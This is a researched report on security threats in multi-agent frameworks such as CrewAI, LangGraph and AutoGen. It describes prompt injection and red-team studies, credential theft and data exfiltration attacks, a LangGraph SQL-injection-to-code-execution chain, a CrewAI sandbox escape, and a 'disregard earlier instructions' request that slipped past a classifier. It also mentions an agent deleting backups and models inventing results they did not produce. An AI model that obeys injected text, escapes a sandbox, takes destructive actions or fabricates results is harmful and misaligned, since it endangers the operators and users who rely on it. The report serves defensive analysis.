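# Security threats in multi-agent frameworks such as CrewAI and LangGraph: memory poisoning, resource exhaustion, identity manipulation and insecure code generation

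## Agent frameworks and what their agents share

An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which one or more agents carry out tasks in several steps. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools such as web search or a code editor, and reading the results. The framework supplies the loop, the connections to tools, the message passing and the memory. CrewAI, LangGraph and AutoGen are among the best-known frameworks, and all three are open source. LangGraph has over 50 million downloads a month, according to *From SQLi to RCE*, a security analysis from the firm Check Point (Porat, 2026).

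Developers combine agents to divide work, so that one searches, another writes and another checks. To cooperate, the agents have to share configuration, tools, messages and memory, which can spread a fault or an attack from one agent to the rest. Memory poisoning puts false or harmful content into an agent's stored memory, where it influences later behaviour. Resource exhaustion uses up computing capacity, storage, tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for), money or permitted steps until a service fails or costs too much. Identity manipulation makes an agent act under a false role, or makes others accept a false sender or a false authority. Insecure code generation produces code that contains an exploitable weakness. Resource exhaustion and insecure code generation can both happen without an attacker. Two agents can hand a task back and forth until the budget is gone, and a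 model can write a vulnerable function in response to an ordinary request.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text from text, so the framework carries out actions for it. The framework first assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool and any text retrieved from memory. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which becomes the next prompt. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the framework reaches its step limit.

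*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, gives the example of a request to update a file. A planner works out the steps, then an actor calls a file-reading tool, generates the new content and calls a file-writing tool. In a simple agent one model does both jobs, while more complex systems use separate models. The survey also separates retrieval tools, which bring information in, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. With both kinds of tool, the model only outputs a request, and ordinary code carries it out with whatever permissions that code has.

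A model receives all information about its situation as text, including the developer's instructions and web pages written by strangers. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model obeys as an instruction, even though the text's author had no authority to give one. For example, a page about a software library might tell AI assistants to recommend a different library. An agent that only reports this sentence has treated it as data, but if the agent recommends the other library because of the sentence, the injection has worked. Kim and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker controls part of the user's input, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in an outside source that the agent later retrieves. They describe an attacker who can only alter outside sources as the most constrained of their adversaries, but highly realistic.

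### How the three frameworks arrange agents

CrewAI organizes agents into a team, called a crew, and requires a written role, goal and backstory for each agent. In a sample from CrewAI's *Agents*, the role is a senior data researcher, the goal is to uncover new developments in a topic, and the backstory describes an agent that finds the most relevant information and presents it clearly. Two agents with different roles can run on the same underlying model, so a coder and a reviewer may differ only in a few sentences of prompt and in their tools. By default, an agent has no tools, cannot delegate work to other agents, and must give its best answer after 20 iterations, though another CrewAI guide gives the default limit as 25.

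A crew also needs tasks, each with a description and an expected output, and a process that orders them. The default process is sequential. In the sample project bundled with CrewAI, a researcher produces ten bullet points on a topic, and a reporting analyst, whose task names the research task as its context, expands each point into a section of a report. The hierarchical process adds a manager, an orchestrator that assigns work to the other agents and collects their results. CrewAI can create this manager automatically, or the user can supply one. Tasks in this process have no fixed owner, and the manager assigns them by capability, as CrewAI's *How is task execution handled in the hierarchical process?* explains.

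Older versions of CrewAI could also run agent-written code through a built-in interpreter. CrewAI has removed that tool and now advises developers to use an outside sandbox service, which runs code in an isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching the host machine.

LangGraph, developed by the company LangChain, models a workflow as a graph made of state, nodes and edges. The state is the data that all nodes share. A node is a function that reads the state, does some work and returns an update, and it may call a language model. An edge determines which node runs next. A developer can build an agent from one node that calls a model and another that runs its tools, with an edge from the tool node back to the model node.

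The state consists of named slots called channels. A new value normally replaces the old one, but a developer can attach a reducer, a function that combines the current value with the update. Suppose the state holds the status "draft" and a list with one message. If a node returns the status "final" and a second message, the status becomes "final", and a reducer that appends adds the second message to the list. Execution advances in super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. By default, a run can have up to 10,007 super-steps in the Python version and 25 in the JavaScript version that LangChain's *Graph API* describes.

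LangGraph stores data between steps and between sessions with two components, a checkpointer and a store. The checkpointer saves a snapshot of the state at every super-step and files it under a thread identifier. LangChain counts four snapshots for a graph with two nodes in sequence: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. A program can use the snapshots to recover from a crash, wait for a person's approval or replay a run from an earlier point. The store holds long-term memory, and LangChain recommends it for preferences, facts and shared knowledge that should outlast a thread. A conversation with a new thread identifier starts with an empty state, but its nodes can still reach everything in the store.

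AutoGen, originally from Microsoft, models cooperation between agents as conversation. In its group chat, agents post to a shared message thread and a manager selects who speaks next. In a handoff, an agent calls a tool that transfers control to another agent. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same seven-agent university information system twice, once with AutoGen handoffs and once with a CrewAI manager. In the AutoGen version, the receiving agent got the full conversation history, and specialists could transfer control directly to one another. In the CrewAI version, all communication ran through the orchestrator, making it a single point of failure but also a convenient place to monitor and filter messages.

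### Who writes and who reads

Developers write the configuration, and anyone else who can change the project's files can edit it. The framework reads all of it, and each agent's model receives its own role and instructions as part of the prompt. Users can sometimes write part of the configuration too. CrewAI lets a role, goal or backstory contain placeholders, such as a topic, and fills them in from the inputs to a run. If an application fills a placeholder with a customer's words, the customer has written part of the agent's configuration. The configuration also includes credentials. CrewAI's sample project keeps the keys for the model provider and the search service in one file of environment variables. An agent can use a key without its model seeing it, because the tool supplies the key. By default, any tool that runs in the same process can read every key in that file.

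The text that agents receive through tools comes from a wider range of people. A developer chooses which tools an agent gets, but the tool's author, often a third party, writes its code, name and description, and the model uses the name and description to decide which tool to call. Kim and colleagues list malicious instructions in tool names and descriptions as a separate attack route. The results that a tool returns come from whoever controls the source, such as the owner of a website, the sender of an email or a colleague with access to a document. The agent that called the tool reads the result first, and other agents read whatever it passes on or changes in a shared file or database.

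Each framework passes messages between agents differently. CrewAI's sequential process puts the output of earlier tasks into the prompts of later ones, and an AutoGen handoff carries the whole conversation across. LangGraph gives its nodes the widest access. A developer can declare which channels a node takes as input, but according to LangChain the node can still update all the others. The usual reducer for messages appends new ones and updates existing ones by their identifier, so one node can revise a message that another node wrote. Code outside the graph can also write to the state if it has access to the checkpointer. LangChain provides a function that edits the saved state of a thread, and its caller can specify which node the edit should appear to come from. The edit creates a new snapshot and keeps the original, so an investigator can compare the two.

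Of the things agents share, memory lasts longest, and it is the hardest to see who wrote it. When memory is on in CrewAI, all agents in a crew share one store unless a developer gives an agent its own. According to CrewAI's *Memory*, the crew automatically extracts separate facts from each task's output and saves them, and before each task the agent retrieves relevant records and adds them to its prompt. If a new fact closely resembles an existing record, a language model determines whether to keep, update or delete the older one. Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to an internal adversary, who already has access to the agent's components. Automatic saving weakens that assumption because a sentence from a public web page can enter the store through a task's output.

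Both frameworks offer ways to divide memory. A CrewAI developer can confine an agent to a private branch of the store, grant it read-only access to several branches, or tag records with their source. The calling code supplies the tag, so the tag is only as trustworthy as that code. In LangGraph, any node can read and write the store, which is divided into namespaces, typically one for each user. A search of one namespace also covers any namespaces nested under it, so users' memories stay separate only if the application uses the right namespace every time.

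### Identifiers, scores and success rates

Much of the evidence about these threats comes from vulnerability advisories and experiments. An advisory usually carries a CVE, a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-67644 identifies a flaw in one of LangGraph's checkpointers, which Porat analysed and LangChain has patched. Many advisories add a severity score, most often on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above is critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage would follow. It does not measure how many installations are exposed, which can depend on a single choice by the developer.

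Experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Those definitions vary widely, and some are weak. Nguyen and Husain ran 13 test prompts against five models in two frameworks, and the models refused 41.5% of the 130 cases. The paper's abstract concludes that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded. But it also describes "hallucinated compliance", in which a model invents an output without carrying out the attack, and one of the 13 prompts was a legitimate request for student data, included as a baseline. The share of cases the models did not refuse is therefore an upper bound on what attackers achieved. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current ones.

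### A software crew at work

A small web shop might use a crew of four agents to maintain its order system. The manager assigns work, the researcher searches the web, the coder edits files and runs code in a sandbox, and the reviewer reads changes before the shop uses them. The crew runs on CrewAI's hierarchical process with memory switched on and no private branches, so all four agents read from and add to one memory store. They also share one set of credentials: a key for the model provider, a key for the search service and an access token for the code repository. Only the coder needs to write to the repository, but the researcher's tools run in the same process and could read the token too.

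A member of staff asks for a function that reads a file of orders and returns the total for each month. The manager's first prompt contains this request, a description of the other agents and a record from an earlier session that the shop writes dates with the year first. The manager gives the researcher the research task. The researcher's model replies with a search call, and the framework runs the search with the shared key and adds the results to the next prompt. After another call to open a documentation page, the researcher answers in two sentences that Python's standard CSV module is sufficient. The crew extracts that recommendation as a fact and saves it to memory.

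The coder receives its task, with the researcher's answer and the record about dates in the prompt. It writes the function and calls the sandbox to test it on a sample file. The run fails on an empty line, the sandbox returns the error message as the tool's result, and the coder's next attempt works. The coder saves the code to the repository with the access token. The reviewer reads the code and the coder's message and finds no test for a file without orders. The manager sends that comment to the coder, which adds the test. The reviewer then approves the change, and the manager tells the staff member that the function is ready.

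Only the researcher reads the documentation page. The coder works from a two-sentence summary, and the reviewer judges the code without seeing either. A week later, another staff member asks for a list of late deliveries, also from a file, and the saved recommendation enters the coder's prompt before any research begins. It is now a plain statement in the crew's memory, and unless a developer has set up source tags, the record doesn't link it to the page or its author.

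## What makes a threat specific to a framework

Only some of the threats to the web shop's crew have much to do with CrewAI. A bug in CrewAI's own code might let a stranger read files on the shop's server. The coder agent might accept a false recommendation because it came from the researcher agent. The researcher might obey an instruction on a documentation page, as any agent that reads the web might. People call all of these "framework threats", but they require different responses. The shop can install an update to fix the bug. It has to change what its agents share to guard against the false recommendation, and limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text to guard against the instruction on the page.

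### Three meanings and two tests

In the narrowest sense, a threat is specific to a framework when it comes from a flaw in that framework's code. An example is the flaw Porat analysed in a LangGraph checkpointer. It affects only programs that use a vulnerable version of that component, and a patch fixes it.

The phrase can also mean a risk that exists only because agents share information or tasks. For example, one agent may save a poisoned record that another reads, an agent may receive a message falsely attributed to the manager, or two agents may keep handing the same task back to each other. These risks can appear in any framework that provides shared memory, messages or delegation.

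In the loosest sense, a framework-specific threat is a general risk of language-model agents that a framework's defaults make better or worse. Prompt injection, for example, works against a single agent written without any framework. But a framework's defaults determine how many steps an agent can take, whether memory saves new facts automatically, and whether an agent receives a whole conversation or only a summary.

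Two questions help to tell these apart: would the threat remain after a change of framework, and would it remain with only one agent? A code flaw goes away with a change of framework. If the shop moves its crew to AutoGen, the CrewAI bug no longer matters, though AutoGen may have bugs of its own. A sharing risk goes away when only one agent is left. A general risk remains in both cases, but its likelihood or the damage it does may change. A bug in the code that one framework uses to pass messages between agents goes away in either case.

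The framework test checks whether a threat remains possible in another framework, not whether it remains equally likely. If the shop rebuilt its crew in LangGraph, an attacker could still poison its memory. But CrewAI saves facts to the store automatically, while in LangGraph the developer would have to write that step, so one common route to poisoning would exist only if the developer chose to add it.

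The single-agent test also has a complication, because removing agents can make a risk worse. The shop's researcher reads web pages and doesn't need to write to the code repository. A single agent would have to do both, so an instruction on a web page would directly reach a model that can change the shop's code. Passing the test therefore shows only that a threat does not depend on having several agents, which is not a reason to use just one.

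*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and applied a rule close to the single-agent test: an attack counted as multi-agent only if interaction between agents was central to it. Of the 284 distinct attacks it found, 18 met this rule, while 70 worked by manipulating tools or their descriptions and 57 by prompt injection. The counts cover only documented attacks, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Still, they suggest that most known attacks on agents do not need a second agent.

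### Faults without an attacker

A second distinction concerns the cause. Some threats need an external attacker, while others arise from the agents' internal behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether the latter belong under security at all. Truong-Le and colleagues left out ordinary model errors, hallucinations and general loss of performance. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, drew the line elsewhere in its 2025 Top 10 for agents. The last entry on that list is "rogue agents", with the example of an agent that deletes backups to reduce costs, according to the summary by Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. (Tam Nguyen, the first author, is not the Nguyen of the CrewAI and AutoGen experiment.)

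Accidents should not count as threats, because only an attacker adapts to defenses. A limit that stops every accidental loop may fail against someone who studies it and stays just below it. Counting the two together also muddles the evidence, since an experiment on how often attackers can force a loop doesn't show how often loops start by themselves.

However, insecure code can be a security threat even if no attacker was involved in producing it. Most ordinary software vulnerabilities begin as programmers' mistakes, before any attacker is involved. Likewise, a model that writes a vulnerable function in response to a harmless request creates a security problem as soon as the shop uses the function.

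A loop between two agents is harder to classify. It ends when the budget runs out and usually leaves nothing for an attacker to exploit, but it becomes a security problem if an outsider can trigger it, for instance by sending the shop an order file so unusual that the coder and the reviewer never agree on how to handle it. Developers can rarely tell in advance which loops outsiders could trigger.

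A fault that no attacker caused can reasonably count as a security threat if it leaves a weakness that an attacker could use, or if an outsider could cause it on purpose. Vulnerable code leaves such a weakness, and an outsider could deliberately trigger many loops. Neither condition applies to a researcher agent that sometimes recommends a slow library, so the shop can treat that as a quality problem.

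### Where the four threats fall

The table places the four named threats on both distinctions.

| Threat | After a change of framework | With one agent left | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Remains; defaults for saving and sharing matter | Remains, but affects only that agent's later work | Possible, if an agent saves its own mistake |
| Resource exhaustion | Remains; step limits differ | Repeated tool calls remain; loops between agents disappear | Common form: a loop |
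| Identity manipulation | Remains; ways of naming a sender differ | False roles remain; false senders among agents disappear | Unusual |
| Insecure code generation | Remains; it comes mainly from the model | Remains, and no other agent reviews the code | Common form: an ordinary request |

None of the four threats is inherently a code flaw, although an attacker can use a code flaw to carry out any of them. Each has a basic form that survives both tests, and all but insecure code generation also have a form that exists only between agents. Identity manipulation depends most on having several agents. In conventional distributed systems, programs prove their identity with cryptographic keys. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) points out that agents often rely instead on role descriptions and the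 context of the conversation. Anyone who can alter that text can impersonate an agent.

Of the four threats, insecure code generation depends least on the framework, because the model would write much the same vulnerable function for a single agent or in a plain chat window. The framework affects what happens to the code next. It can run the code immediately, send it to a sandbox or pass it to a reviewer.

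### The same attacks on CrewAI and AutoGen

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued in 2025 that most risks do not depend on the framework. The team built an investment assistant twice, once in CrewAI and once in AutoGen, with the same instructions, models and tools. An orchestrator passed each customer's request to either a news agent or a stock agent. The news agent could search and read the web. The stock agent could query a database of portfolios, look up prices and run Python code.

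The team then ran nine attacks on both versions. Three revealed which agents the system contained, what their instructions were and what inputs their tools accepted. One used the web reader to reach a server on the company's private network. Two used the code interpreter to steal credentials, one from a shared folder and the other from a cloud provider's internal service. Two more misused the database tool to read records the customer had no right to see. In the last, a malicious web page caused the assistant to send the user's conversation to the attacker.

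Unit 42 concluded that the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. For example, if a database tool inserts a user's text directly into a query, the user can change what the query does, whichever framework called the tool. Most of the nine attacks don't depend on having multiple agents either. A single agent with all the tools would be open to every attack except the one that lists the other agents.

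The comparison supports only limited conclusions. Both versions used the same tools, so any vulnerability in a tool appeared in both, and the team was not looking for bugs in the frameworks' own code. The assistant also forgot everything at the end of a session, so the comparison can't support conclusions about long-term memory. It shows that an attack can work in both frameworks, but not that it works equally often in each. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for agents built on any framework, so the conclusion also suits its business, though that alone is no reason to doubt it.

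Nguyen and Husain measured frequency, and their results suggest the opposite. Their university information system refused 34 of 65 test prompts (52.3%) in AutoGen and 20 of 65 (30.8%) in CrewAI. Each combination of the 13 scenarios and five models has a single result per framework, and any one of those results could be due to chance because language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

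Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. In the full table of outcomes, the two frameworks had the same result in 51 of the 65 combinations of model and scenario. In the other 14, the attack succeeded in CrewAI and failed in AutoGen. Random variation would normally produce at least a few cases of the reverse. There is probably a systematic difference between the two systems, but it isn't necessarily the framework.

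Differences in prompt wording may explain why the two frameworks produced different results. Only two of the 13 prompts were identical in both frameworks, and some of the others gave different instructions. In one scenario, the CrewAI prompt told the orchestrator not to delegate and to list its own tools, while the AutoGen prompt told it to pass the request to the academic advising agent. Twelve of the 14 differences in results occurred in scenarios with different wording. On one of the identical prompts, the CrewAI system complied when running four of the five models and the AutoGen system when running three. On the other, the counts were three and two. Amazon's Nova Pro produced both of those differences.

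One of the two identical prompts was the legitimate request for a student's record, but the scoring counted answering it as a successful attack and declining it as a refusal. Excluding that scenario leaves the gap between the frameworks about the same, with refusal rates of 51.7% for AutoGen and 30.0% for CrewAI.

The scoring of invented outputs also has a small effect on CrewAI's refusal rate. When a prompt told the CrewAI system to read a page on an internal server, xAI's Grok 2 made up the page's HTML. When another prompt told the system to search files for secrets, Grok 2 returned an encoded version of "Hello world!". Nguyen and Husain admit that such answers are hard to classify, but their table records both as successes. Counting them as refusals would raise the rate to 33.8%. In another recorded success, Grok 2 actually wrote and ran code to fetch a cloud credential, and the attempt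 failed only because the test machine was not on Google's cloud.

The definition of a refusal may have favoured AutoGen, because a case counted as rejected if the agents made no progress, even if they never declined. Nova Pro sometimes went into repetitive loops or passed a task from agent to agent. The paper calls this a passive defence, though an operator who pays for every step might not consider it security. The AutoGen version let specialists hand tasks directly to each other, which gave them more ways to get stuck.

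Grok 2 and Nova Pro produced ten of the 14 differences between AutoGen and CrewAI. Grok 2 refused eight prompts in AutoGen but only two in CrewAI. With the other three models, the AutoGen system refused 18 of 39 prompts and the CrewAI system refused 14. Nine of the 14 differences came from scenarios that only asked the agents to describe themselves, their instructions or their tools. Those descriptions are useful to an attacker but do little harm by themselves.

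Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to how each system passed work along. In AutoGen, each handoff gives the model another chance to refuse, and the specialist can see the suspicious request in the conversation it receives. In CrewAI, the orchestrator may rephrase the request and remove the signs that something is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It also concerns how the agents cooperate, and both frameworks let developers choose among several patterns of cooperation. A better test would keep the wording fixed, repeat each case many times and build more than one pattern in each framework.

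The two studies are compatible because an attack can be possible in both frameworks, as Unit 42 showed, and still succeed more often in one of them. If a better experiment confirmed the gap, that would be evidence that a framework's defaults and usual patterns change the size of a general risk, but it would not reveal a flaw in CrewAI's code.

### How taxonomies draw the line

Lists of agent threats mostly group them by what goes wrong and hardly mention the framework. OWASP's Top 10 for agents, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, uses flaws in particular products only as examples. A remote code execution flaw in the agent-building tool Langflow illustrates supply-chain vulnerabilities, and one in the early agent program Auto-GPT illustrates unexpected code execution. Only two of the ten entries clearly require more than one agent: insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures,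 in which a compromised agent corrupts others that depend on it.

This list covers the four threats unevenly. Memory poisoning has its own entry. Identity manipulation falls partly under identity and privilege abuse and partly under insecure communication. Insecure code generation is not fully covered, because the entry on unexpected code execution concerns code that runs when it should not and leaves out vulnerable code that an agent writes and a developer later deploys. Resource exhaustion has no entry of its own, although an earlier OWASP document on agent threats included resource overload, according to Unit 42.

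Nguyen and colleagues went much further and listed 193 threats in nine categories, including memory poisoning, identity and provenance, and the exploitation of trust between agents. They then scored 16 security frameworks against the list. These frameworks are bodies of guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, not software libraries. OWASP's guidance on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the paper measures coverage in two ways.

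The list began as the output of a generative AI model, which was prompted to reason like an attacker about each part of an agent system. The model produced about 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified specialist in agent systems then reviewed. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differs from the known risks of a single model. A model given that instruction will usually produce a difference, so the list is poor evidence that a threat depends on several agents. One entry, for example, concerns monitoring dashboards that people with screen readers cannot navigate properly, a fault that a single agent's dashboard could just as easily have. Most entries describe a possible mechanism that nobody has demonstrated, and the search for evidence on each threat was still under way when the list was published.

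The taxonomy is more useful where it compares the frameworks directly. A LangGraph node acts on whatever is in the shared state, an AutoGen agent acts on the conversation, and a CrewAI worker acts on the manager's description of the task. Depending on the framework, an attacker would try to alter a field in the state, a chat message or a task description. These entries are also hypotheses, but they give a developer something specific to check.

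### What researchers have tested

Research on the security of language-model agents is uneven. Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 (66%) dealt with attacks on an agent's inputs, such as prompt injection and attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Only four (4.7%) dealt with the stage at which an agent calls tools or runs code. Three papers examined memory poisoning, three the injection of malicious code and two escapes from a sandbox. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 47 to 12.

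Hossain and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience. Testing a malicious prompt requires only access to a model, whereas testing code execution requires a working agent, realistic tools and an environment that the agent can safely damage. The number of papers on a threat is therefore a poor measure of its danger.

Reviews also differ on how much of the work concerns multi-agent systems. Hossain and colleagues assigned 39 of their 85 papers (46%) to that category. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found mostly single-agent experiments. They separated threats that appear in the literature from threats that someone has tested, and 22 of their 66 studies had both run a concrete attack on an agent and published code, prompts or data. That stricter selection may explain much of the difference, since it is easier to write about a multi-agent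 system than to build one and release the materials. Published discussion of the risks from sharing between agents is therefore considerably more common than experiments that others can inspect.

Memory poisoning has received more attention recently. Hossain and colleagues' earlier review found three papers on it. Truong-Le and colleagues, who searched up to July 2026, found attacks on memory or on document collections that agents search in 21 of their 98 sources. Their category is broader, so the two counts do not give a rate of growth, but the later review had far more research to draw on.

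The 85-paper review by Hossain and colleagues barely covers two of the four threats, resource exhaustion and insecure code generation. It has no category for resource exhaustion and mentions rate limits and quotas only as a way to contain a compromised agent. Its code injection category covers malicious input that ends up in code an agent runs, but not a vulnerable function that an agent writes for an honest user, which is the form the web shop is most likely to meet.

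## Security flaws in the frameworks' own code

Most of the flaws in CrewAI's and LangGraph's own code are types that existed long before language models. A function may insert a user's text into a database query, open any file a caller names, or rebuild a saved object without checking what it is. These flaws are in the library's code, so an application can have them even if its developer writes every prompt carefully.

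An attack on an agent framework can do more damage than the same attack on an ordinary website, because the program has access to so much. An attacker who can run code in the web shop's crew can use the model key at the shop's expense and change the shop's software with the repository token. Stored conversations and memory may be confidential, and the agents read them back later, so an attacker who alters them can also alter what the agents do.

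### The LangGraph checkpointer chain

In June 2026, Porat showed how two flaws in LangGraph combine to let someone who can search saved runs execute code on the server. LangGraph has a function that returns earlier snapshots of a thread, and a program can narrow the search with a filter of keys and values, such as the key "user_id" and the value "alice". One of these flaws, CVE-2025-67644, is in the SQLite checkpointer, which stores snapshots in a database file and turns the filter into an SQL query. The checkpointer passed the values to the database separately from the query text, which is safe, but inserted the keys directly into the text. A key with a quotation mark in the right place could end the quoted part early, and the database would read the rest of the key as SQL.

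On its own, the query flaw exposes data. LangChain's GitHub advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), gives the example of a key that makes the filter's condition always true, so the search returns every checkpoint. Porat's attack instead uses a standard SQL command that adds rows to a query's result. The attacker adds one invented row and puts data of their choice in the column that normally holds a snapshot. The database never stores this row, but LangGraph receives it and treats it as a saved snapshot.

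LangGraph then decodes the snapshot. By default, it saves state in msgpack, a compact binary format, with an extension for rebuilding Python objects. The saved data names a module, a function in that module and an argument, and the decoder called the function without checking whether it was safe. An attacker could use this decoding flaw, CVE-2026-28277, to run code on the server with a false snapshot, for example by naming the function that runs operating system commands. The attack does not involve a language model, so defences against prompt injection would not stop it.

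The chain works only if a team hosts LangGraph itself with the SQLite checkpointer, and its application lets users search the history with filter keys they choose. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, is not affected because it runs on PostgreSQL and customers cannot install a different checkpointer. LangChain argued in its GitHub advisory that people who can choose arbitrary filter keys probably already have legitimate access to the database. Even if they do, permission to search a database does not include permission to run commands on the server.

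LangChain rated the two flaws separately, and neither rating accounts for an attacker using them together. The query flaw has a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) rates the decoding flaw as moderate because an attacker would first need write access to the checkpoint database, which would already be a serious incident. In that advisory, from March 2026, LangChain wrote that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. This was reasonable for anyone who had installed the fix for the query flaw, released three months earlier. On an older installation, however, an attacker could use the query flaw to place a false snapshot in a query's result, without write access to the database.

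Porat also reported CVE-2026-27022, a flaw in the checkpointer for the Redis database, and described it as SQL injection with the same preconditions. LangChain's advisory on GitHub, *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026), differs on both points. The affected JavaScript package uses Redis's own query language rather than SQL, and an unescaped "or" symbol can extend a search from one thread to all of them. An attacker needs to control only a filter's values, which many applications let their users set. The flaw exposes other users' conversations but does not let the attacker run code.

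### Patches and what they leave open

Porat's page and LangChain's advisories agree on the updates that fix these three flaws, but other details conflict. Porat's timeline misprints CVE-2026-28277 as CVE-2026-28227. It also attributes the fix to version 4.0.1 of a separate package, langgraph-checkpoint, while the advisory and Porat's summary list version 1.0.10 of LangGraph. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), states "No known patch is public", which the advisory contradicts.

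LangChain's decoding fix, a strict mode that rebuilds only types on an approved list, also does little until a developer turns it on. Without it, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type and decodes it anyway, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*. In *How to register type in langgraph*, the forum user sog got this warning from the later version 1.1.4, along with a notice that a future version would block such types. The user had tried to approve the type through an environment variable that does not exist.

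LangGraph has had several similar flaws, and one of them was easier to reach than Porat's chain. LangChain described it in GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025). If a value contained an illegal Unicode character, msgpack could not encode it, so LangGraph saved the state as JSON instead. The JSON decoder could also call functions named in the data. An attacker therefore only had to get one such character and a malicious function call into the saved state, and LangGraph would run the call when it next loaded the state.

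NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in its packages, lists a similar problem in LangGraph's cache. PyPA, which maintains Python's packaging tools, listed another flaw in the JSON decoder in July 2026 (*LangGraph Checkpoint*, 2026). GCVE's vulnerability database page *Langgraphjs* lists an August flaw in the MongoDB checkpointer that could expose one customer's saved state to another. The table gives the fixed versions.

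| Flaw | What an attack requires | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| JSON fallback (CVE-2025-64439) | Untrusted data in the saved state | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| SQLite query (CVE-2025-67644) | Control of filter keys | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| Redis query (CVE-2026-27022) | Control of filter keys or values | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| Cache decoding | Caching switched on, which is not the default | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
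| Msgpack decoding (CVE-2026-28277) | Write access to checkpoints, or the SQLite query flaw | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| JSON decoding | Write access to checkpoints | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |
| MongoDB query (CVE-2026-48121) | Control of thread identifiers that the application does not check | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-mongodb 1.3.1 |

A team that installed the exact versions Porat recommended in June could still have the JSON decoding flaw, because the fix came later and in a different package.

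### CrewAI's code interpreter and other tools

Porat, then at the security company Cyata, also found four flaws in CrewAI. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, notified CrewAI in January 2026 and published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) at the end of March.

Two of the flaws concern the code interpreter that CrewAI has since removed. It normally ran an agent's Python code in Docker, which isolates programs in containers. If Docker was unavailable, the interpreter switched to a weaker sandbox that only blocked a list of dangerous Python modules. The list left out ctypes, a standard module that can call functions written in C, so an agent's code could use it to escape the sandbox (CVE-2026-2275). CrewAI also did not check that Docker was still running, which led to the same weak sandbox (CVE-2026-2287).

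CrewAI replied that the interpreter did check for Docker before each execution, and that its documentation described the fallback. It conceded that the interpreter switched to the fallback silently and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. The problem was therefore what the interpreter did when the check failed.

The other two flaws are in different tools. CVE-2026-2285 let the tool that loads JSON files open any file on the server that its process could read. CVE-2026-2286 let CrewAI's document search tools fetch any web address. This flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an internal address that outsiders cannot reach, such as the cloud service that issues the server's credentials.

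An attacker could reach all four flaws through prompt injection. If the web shop had used the old interpreter, an instruction on a documentation page might have passed through the researcher agent's summary and led the coder agent to run malicious code. Docker would have kept that code in a container, but if Docker wasn't running, CrewAI's flaw could have let the code take over the server, which held the shop's credentials.

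CrewAI told CERT/CC on 20 May 2026 that current releases fix all four vulnerabilities. It said that removing the interpreter had eliminated both sandboxes and that it had added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. Developers can disable the path checks with an environment variable. CERT/CC's revised note includes CrewAI's statement, but its older section on solutions still lists no complete patch. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* also describes the situation before the fixes.

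LangChain has included tools that run code written by a model. One of them, PALChain in the experimental package, turns a question into a Python program and executes it. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave PALChain a prompt that forbade reading a file of secrets and put a classifier in front of it to catch injections. They ran each of four requests five times. The classifier caught an obvious injection that asked PALChain to send the file to an outside server. It labelled a plain request for the file as safe, but PALChain did not read the file. Another request told PALChain to disregard earlier instructions about files and claimed that the contents were harmless. The classifier let this request through, and PALChain read the file in four of the five runs.

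Five runs are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but one success shows that the classifier and the written rule were inadequate protection. A sandbox with no access to the file would have stopped the attack whatever the model did.

### Failing open and failing closed

CrewAI's interpreter failed open. When a safeguard was missing, it ran code with less protection instead of refusing to run it. LangGraph has also failed open in several places. It saved state as JSON when msgpack could not encode a value, and its cache could fall back to pickle, a Python format whose decoder can run code. By default, it still decodes unregistered types in msgpack data after a warning.

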